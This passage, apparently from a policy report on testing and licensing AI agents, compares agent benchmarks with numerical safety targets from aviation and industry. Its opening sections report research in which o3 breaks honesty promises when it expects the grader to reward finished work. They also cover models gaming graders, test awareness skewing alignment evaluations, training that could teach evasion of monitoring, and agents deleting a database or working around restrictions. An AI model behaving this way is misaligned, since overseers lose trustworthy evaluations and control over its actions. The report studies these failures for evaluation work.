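4. Give both copies a programming task that they can finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor, and count how often they break it.

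| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% broke the promise | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

Each figure comes from about 300 runs, so the increase in the gap from 16 to 78 points is far too large to be due to chance. The later version would seem fairly trustworthy in an evaluator's test that appeared to reward honesty, but it could break most of its promises in a workplace that seemed to reward finished work.

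These percentages don't apply to the o3 that customers used, which had safety training. Højmark and colleagues also implanted sharply opposed beliefs, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others. The experiment does show that a model's good behaviour can depend on its beliefs about marking, and that more training can strengthen this dependence.

Stating a test's objective in the instructions can change the result too. Højmark and colleagues avoided doing this because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test and do what the evaluator seems to want. In one transcript, GPT-5.5 read that the grader and the user preferred different styles of code, treated the conflict as a trap, and chose the user's style. That choice may have been another attempt to satisfy a grader, even though it favoured the user.

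Models sometimes reason openly in this way. In a transcript from OpenAI, a model deciding what to tell a board considers which answer will "maximize final reward". Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of alignment evaluations.

This is the strongest reason not to license an agent on staged tests alone, since better questions and answer keys won't remove it. But a record from use is similarly weak if the agent behaves well only where it expects monitoring. METR (2026) notes that continued training could teach models to evade the monitoring system, and that an outside evaluator can't rule this out before release without deep access to the developer's internal systems. A model that had learned to evade monitoring could also have a clean record in use.

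### Test conditions and working conditions

Even if a test is fair and the agent doesn't game it, the test may still differ from the job. Kirgis and colleagues looked at 13 airline tasks in which the simulated customer pushes for something the policy forbids. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. It would therefore be much more expensive for a business with many persistent customers.

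Language can also affect scores. *J-tau* (2026) is a Japanese version of the τ-bench tasks. On the tasks that needed no repair, which allow a direct comparison, agents tended to score lower in Japanese than in English.

The scaffold around the model may differ too. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's headline score on a test from the ARC Prize foundation depended on a particular scaffold. The foundation lists a score of 62.7% with the standard scaffold and will now publish results for both. In the same launch, OpenAI's published score for its Sol model on a security test rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, but the higher figure used a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy. OpenAI advises evaluators to state which claim their set-up was designed to test. A high score with the best available scaffold is good evidence of what a model could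 do, but much weaker evidence of what a shop's agent will do.

Evaluators can reduce these differences by testing agents on real work, but such trials also have limits. An employee at the research group Epoch AI chose three tasks that people there had done and spent 30 to 60 minutes on each, trying to get agents to complete it on their own. The employee acknowledged that more effort could have improved the results, so such a trial can underestimate an agent. The tasks were also chosen because they should be relatively hard for AI, which makes the results a poor guide to how agents would handle the rest of the job.

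### What tests have predicted

Tests have predicted the kinds of failure better than their frequency. In 2024, Levy and colleagues' benchmark already included rules against deleting records without asking, and the following year Replit's agent deleted a live database. In the 2025 benchmark of performance targets, models broke constraints to reach a goal, and in October 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had worked around restrictions on real websites. A company that had read the test results would have had good reason to protect its database from deletion, but could not have estimated how many deletions to expect per year.

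Kirgis and colleagues cite a more direct comparison for software, a 2026 study by Whitfill and colleagues on SWE-bench, whose tasks come from real faults in public software. The people who maintain that software would not have accepted about half of the solutions that passed the automatic checks.

The figure covers only solutions that passed, and judging the test also requires the acceptance rate for those that failed. If maintainers would accept 50% of passing solutions and 5% of failing ones, a passing solution is ten times as likely to be accepted as a failing one, and the test is very informative. If they would accept 50% of both, the test is useless for predicting acceptance. A maintainer's acceptance is also an expert opinion, and the code might still cause trouble later.

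Self-driving cars offer some evidence that a system can be judged before it has a long record of use. Waymo removed its safety drivers partly based on results from simulation and supervised driving, and the 82% reduction in injury crashes since then suggests that the decision was sound. But Waymo would have made the same decision if it had expected a reduction of 20% or 95%, so the outcome does little to show how accurate its predictions were. Waymo also expanded gradually, so it had evidence from use to inform each later decision.

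Even an excellent test will seem to predict little when researchers compare scores with outcomes only among deployed agents. Companies tend to reject agents that test badly, so the agents in use have similar scores. Height is likewise a poor predictor of who will win among professional basketball players, because nearly all of them are tall.

### A study that could settle it

In a good study, developers or independent testers would register each agent's scores, its exact version and scaffold, and a predicted rate of violations per 1,000 requests before anyone knew the outcomes. Shops would then use the agents with real customers for a set period. Auditors who didn't know the scores would check a random sample of finished requests, including those with no complaint.

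The study would need some agents with poor scores. To protect customers, a clerk could review each of these agents' decisions before any money moved, while the auditors judged the agent's original decision. The testers could then replay real requests to the agents in a staged setting. If an agent broke rules in the shop but obeyed them in the replay, it was probably responding to the test. If it broke them both times, the original test must have left out the kinds of request that led it to break rules.

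The number of requests the auditors must check depends on what they want to detect. To have an 80% chance of telling an agent with a 2% violation rate from one with a 1% rate, they would have to check about 2,300 requests from each. With 20 agents that comes to 46,000 checks, or roughly 1,500 hours of work at two minutes each. For severe violations at rates of 0.2% and 0.1%, they would need about 23,500 requests per agent. They would also need enough agents to tell a correlation between scores and violation rates from chance. The correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 with ten agents, or about 0.44 with 20.

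If the registered scores predicted both how the agents ranked in use and their approximate violation rates, an official could reasonably license similar agents based on the test. If the scores predicted only the ranking, the test could help a shop choose an agent but could not show that any agent met a limit such as one severe violation per 10,000 requests. If they predicted neither, the official would have to rely on small, supervised deployments.

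A test that predicted behaviour in use would not do so indefinitely, because developers would have a reason to train agents to pass any test required for a licence. The official would need to keep auditing a sample of licensed agents and withdraw the test if its predictions began to fail.

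## Can common standards cover cars, robots and software agents?

An official who licenses software agents that issue refunds may next have to license delivery robots and driverless taxis. A single standard would let the official reuse tests and compare results, but it might overlook the operating context, which determines how much harm a failure does.

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) argues for shared measures. It surveys AI agents for power grids, vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks, and concludes that trustworthiness is "one problem observed from four vantage points". In each field, the critical point is where an agent's interpretation becomes an action, such as a command to the grid or the movement of a motor. Yet a test result for an agent that dispatches electricity and one for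 a drone's flight planner "share no common unit of evidence", so an inspector who understands the first can't use it to judge the second.

The opposing view is that a system can be called safe only for a particular operating context. Suppose a shop and a hospital run agents on the same model, and each agent confuses two people's records once in 10,000 tasks. The shop might accept that rate because each error refunds the wrong person, but the hospital could not accept errors that give patients the wrong drug.

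*How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar concerns from an October 2025 workshop of more than 40 experts at the Brookings Institution. General benchmarks miss how an agent performs in a particular field, so evaluators need help from people who work in it. Like Bent, Tabassi and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree, because a definition based on today's products could soon be out of date.

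The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a standard can define terms or set a development process, a test method or a pass mark. The shop and the hospital could agree on what counts as confusing two records and how to test for it, but set different pass marks.

### Numerical targets in aviation and industry

The best-known numerical target comes from aviation. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US regulator's guidance on the equipment and systems of large aircraft, bases the acceptable probability of a failure on its severity.

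| Severity | Typical effect | Acceptable probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 (for reference only) |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people other than the flight crew | About 1 in 10 million |
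| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

The last row's limit of one catastrophe per billion flight hours applies to each failure condition, meaning one particular way in which the aircraft's systems can fail. People often quote it as if it applied to the whole aircraft. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the objective for all systems together is less than one accident per 10 million hours. If a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that, or one per billion hours.

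No manufacturer could prove such a rate by flying. By the 3 ÷ *r* rule, it would need about 3 billion hours without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years to fly that many.

Engineers can instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts. Suppose an aircraft crashes only if two systems fail in the same hour, and each fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability of a crash in any hour is 1 in 10 billion, a tenth of the target. But if 1% of failures disable both systems at once, the probability is at least 1 in 10 million, 100 times the target. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to look for common causes of failure. With narrow exceptions, it also rejects any design in which a single failure could be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure appears.

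Even in aviation, the FAA treats meeting the numerical target as "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence", and it may accept a catastrophic failure rate up to three times the target. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, it lets manufacturers rely on development assurance, which means checks on how engineers specify, build and verify the system. These checks get stricter as the possible consequences of failure get worse.

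The FAA also drops the target where it can't define the relevant situations. It exempts equipment such as emergency lighting because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate a probability. Instead, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, is less tied to one kind of machine. It assigns a "safety integrity level" to a safety function, such as shutting down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. IEC (1997), a pre-publication text, gives the ranges for these levels. The second edition is IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010).

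| Level | Functions needed rarely: failures per demand | Functions needed often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

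Anyone who borrows these levels has to use the right column. The shop's limit of one severe violation per 10,000 requests is on the border between levels 3 and 4 in the first column, but an agent in constant use belongs in the second. The refund agent handles 1,000 requests a month, or about 1.4 an hour, so the same limit allows about 1.4 severe violations per 10,000 hours. That is 14 times the maximum for even level 1 in the second column. The standard wasn't written for refunds, but a supplier who advertised "level 3" without giving the unit could make a poor agent look excellent.

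Both schemes use a failure rate of one in a billion per hour. The FAA wants catastrophic failures to be at least that rare, while IEC forbids engineers to claim a lower rate for any single system, because it regards that rate as the limit of what relatively complex systems can achieve. IEC also accepts that engineers can predict failure rates only for hardware, and leaves design mistakes to judgement. An LLM agent's violations come mostly from what the model has learned and how developers have set it up, and hardly ever from hardware failure, so nearly all of its risk would be of the kind that IEC does not try to calculate.

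The unit of exposure also affects comparisons between cars and aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours. If one road death counts the same as one aircraft accident, driving is about 2.7 times as dangerous per hour as the aviation objective allows. But an airliner covers about 500 miles in an hour, so driving is about 55 times as dangerous per mile. The International Federation of Airworthiness prefers hours because they relate best to people's lives, though someone deciding how to reach a city 500 miles away would reasonably prefer miles.

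### What makes a target usable

These targets work best when engineers know how a system can fail, keep its design fixed and count how much people use it.

| Condition | Airliner | Driverless car | LLM agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known failure modes | Engineers list failure conditions and trace their causes | Engineers know many, but roads produce surprises | Nobody can list every request that might lead to a violation |
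| Fixed design | The regulator approves a design and assesses changes | The developer updates the software | The shop, the agent's developer or the model's supplier may change it |
| Counted exposure | Flight hours | Miles | No settled unit |

Design changes are a serious problem for LLM agents. Under IEC 61508, anyone who modifies a safety system has to analyse the effects, return to the appropriate stage of development and repeat the stages that follow. If the shop applied that rule, it might have to repeat its tests for each new version of the model. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to NIST by Rabanser, Kapoor and three colleagues, also recommends regular retesting because newer models are not always more reliable.

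Numerical targets may still suit part of an agent system. Al-Refai and colleagues found that the most trustworthy designs let the language model plan but leave the action to a predictable component. Power-grid agents use conventional software for calculations, and some robots have a safety filter between the planner and the motors.

The shop's payment software, which refunds only the card used for the order, is a component of this kind. It has one job and few ways to fail, and the shop can leave it unchanged when the model changes. Each attempt to pay a different card is a demand on the software, and the shop can count these demands. To show with 95% confidence that the software fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts, testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a failure. A hospital could set the same kind of target for software that blocks dangerous doses. But the shop's software would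 still let the agent pay a refund that the customer didn't deserve. Al-Refai and colleagues also warn that such components narrow the gap between reasoning and safe action but don't close it.

### A search for metrics that cross domains

In *Safeguarding autonomous systems* (2022), Müller, Jung and colleagues from the University of Stuttgart looked for shared safety metrics in 40 papers. The papers dated from 2016 to April 2020 and covered land vehicles, ships, aircraft, industrial robots and medical systems.

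In the papers reviewed, researchers in every domain understood safety in terms of risk, but they had no uniform metric for either the probability of harm or its extent. Papers on vehicles often used the distance to an obstacle (55%) as a substitute for the probability of a collision, and assigned every collision the same high severity. About half of all the papers took their metrics from a risk analysis of their own use.

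Distance is a sensible measure for vehicles, but the minimum safe distance depends on context. A gap of one metre may be ample for a slow warehouse robot and far too small for a car on a motorway. A software agent that issues refunds has no equivalent measure.

Müller and colleagues suggest that the method for finding a metric matters more than the metric itself. Some of the papers used System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which engineers look for commands that could be unsafe and work out what might cause them. Both a shipyard and a shop could use this method. For the shop, one unsafe command would be "pay this refund" when the customer has already received it. The cause might be that two databases disagree, and the shop could use the number of duplicate payments as a metric.

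The review is better evidence about vehicles than about autonomous systems in general. It covered 14 papers on land vehicles, three on medical systems and none on today's LLM agents. Only 30% of the approaches allowed the system's model of its surroundings to change during use, so many of the metrics came from settings simpler than the real world.

### What current schemes standardise

Most schemes that could apply to autonomous systems standardise a process. UN Regulation No. 155 and the engineering standard ISO/SAE 21434 require carmakers to manage cybersecurity and keep records that investigators can trace. Al-Refai and colleagues point out that agents in the other three fields they cover have no equivalent requirement. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its use of AI, and a company can meet it without publishing a violation rate.

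UN Regulation No. 157, from 2020, comes closer to a pass mark. It covers cars that keep to their lane by themselves, and requires them to avoid collisions at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. This comparison works because the regulation covers one function. A regulator would find it much harder to define a competent and careful human for everything a software agent might do.

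The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, also focuses on process. Six AI companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and Reuters reports that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor could confirm that a company investigates every incident without learning how often its agents cause incidents.

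| Scheme | What it mainly fixes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FAA guidance | Process, with numerical guidelines | In use; replaced a 1988 version in 2024 |
| IEC 61508 | Process, with target failure rates | Second edition dates from 2010 |
| UN Regulation No. 155 and ISO/SAE 21434 | Process | In use for vehicles |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Pass mark for one driving function | In use |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Process | In use |
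| NIST's work on agents | Test methods and guidance | Consulted in early 2026 |
| CHAI framework | Terms and metrics | Published, without universal pass marks |
| White House accord | Process | Voluntary; minimum standards due in January 2027 |

For AI agents, the work of CHAI and NIST comes closest to a common measure.

CHAI defines more than 50 metrics for health-care agents. It presents published results as reference points and tells each organisation to set thresholds from its own baseline. For example, none of the 16 agents in one safety benchmark scored above 60%. Even the best of them may be unacceptable, and CHAI warns against treating 60% as a target.

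Some of the metrics have little evidence to support them. The framework lists the share of callers who hang up before an agent finishes, but the study it cites is about online health services from 1999 to 2002 and did not measure this. CHAI acknowledges the problem and says users need another study before they adopt a number. A hospital therefore gets a clear formula but no evidence about what a good result would be.

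The framework's treatment of human help would transfer well to other fields. CHAI separates reviews required by policy, justified requests for help from the agent, and rescues after the agent has failed, and it counts only rescues as failures. Suppose that of the 150 interventions in the shop's trial, 110 were approvals required by policy, 25 followed justified requests for help, and 15 were rescues. The intervention rate would be 15%, but the rescue rate would be only 1.5%. A stricter shop that approved every refund by hand would have an intervention rate of 100%, but its rescue rate could still be 1.5%.

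California's new rules for test cars similarly count only takeovers that respond to a system failure. It is encouraging for common terms that two such different fields arrived at much the same definition, though both still depend on someone judging what counts as a failure.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. When it consulted on the security of AI agents, Princeton University asked it to standardise reliability tests like those Rabanser and colleagues had run. Princeton also asked for checks on the quality of benchmarks and for separate guidance on how reliable agents need to be in fields such as health care and finance. Under this plan, a shop and a hospital would run the same kinds of test but apply different limits, much as IEC's integrity levels depend on the consequences of a failure.

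Researchers at Princeton University argue that the four dimensions in those tests must be fundamental because they recur in several industries' safety standards. This supports a common list of topics more than a common measure. Their examples tend to link each standard to one or two of the four dimensions. For instance, they use aviation software standards to illustrate consistent behaviour and the car industry's ISO 21448 to illustrate robustness to unexpected situations. Engineers in two fields can also agree that consistency matters but measure it in unrelated ways.

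The response also applies the researchers' required success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% to autonomous work in critical infrastructure. At one task an hour, even 99.999% means an average of one failure every 100,000 hours. Under the FAA table, that rate would be acceptable for major failures but 10,000 times too high for catastrophic ones. So a success rate can't serve as a common pass mark until somebody has sorted the failures by severity.

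Al-Refai and colleagues propose a similar division between common tests and local limits. One shared test program would inject faults, attacks and corrupted data, and each field would supply its own tasks. They also want levels of assurance that depend on the consequences of failure, as in aviation. They cite a benchmark for drones as proof that one test can cover several aspects of trustworthiness within a field. Nobody has shown that such a test gives comparable results across fields.

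### What buyers can compare now

A buyer who wants to compare today's agents will find little published evidence. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded what developers had disclosed about 30 widely used agents by 31 December 2025. They looked for eight kinds of information on safety, evaluation and social impact for each agent, and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 fields.

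| Type of agent | Fields with no public information | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Business workflow | 69 of 104 | 66% |
| Browser | 24 of 40 | 60% |
| Chat | 42 of 96 | 44% |

Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight fields. The products from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in only one.

Greater autonomy did not guarantee more disclosure. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* identifies 13 agents with frontier levels of autonomy. Developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For the other nine, a buyer might find tests of the underlying model, but these would not cover the tools and permissions that turn a model into an agent. Of all 30 agents in the index, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests.

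An empty field doesn't prove that a developer skipped a test, because Staufer and colleagues used only public information and what developers told them. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments. The completed entries may not be very informative, since the average across the whole index was 14 words. The results are almost a year old, and some developers may have published more since.

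Developers disclosed much more where accepted certificates already existed. Of the 30 agents, 25 had a documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, which deal mainly with data security. This may be because business customers ask for these certificates. But a data security certificate is little evidence of whether an agent follows instructions. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, had compliance certificates and had undergone an outside security test, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results for that test.

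### Why agreement is slow

Commercial secrecy explains some of the missing results, because a developer may not want rivals or attackers to learn where its agent fails. But companies could agree on what counts as a violation and how to test for it without publishing their scores. They can also give confidential evidence to a regulator, as aircraft manufacturers do when they seek approval for a design. Secrecy therefore explains the empty fields in the index better than it explains the lack of common definitions.

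Fast change is a stronger reason for caution about pass marks. Of the 30 agents, 24 were new or gained major features in 2024 and 2025, while the FAA took 36 years to replace its previous guidance on system safety. Al-Refai and colleagues note that aviation and car engineers needed decades to settle on graded levels of assurance. A required score on a benchmark could be obsolete within months. A definition of what counts as a refund to the wrong person should last much longer, so fast change is a poor reason to delay agreeing on terms.

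Tabassi and colleagues warn that good evaluations are expensive, particularly those that involve experts or trials in real workplaces, and doubt that grants alone can support enough independent evaluators. Users of a common test would share the cost of designing it, but each shop would still have to pay for checks on its own requests.

Liability could delay agreement on a common measure or encourage it. Tabassi and colleagues describe responsibility as unclear when an agent acts for a user, since the model's developer, the platform and the business may all have contributed to a mistake. Any of them might resist a measure that a court could later use against it. But a business that has to pay for its agent's mistakes has good reason to demand comparable test results from suppliers. Princeton University cites a 2024 Canadian case in which Air Canada was held responsible for what its chatbot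 told a customer.

Even a business with that incentive may struggle to get the evidence. Staufer and colleagues explain that a company using an agent-building platform can't inspect how the underlying model behaves, while the platform can't anticipate every way its customers will use the agent. If the refund agent paid the wrong person, the shop would know where the money went, but it might need records from two other companies to find out why.
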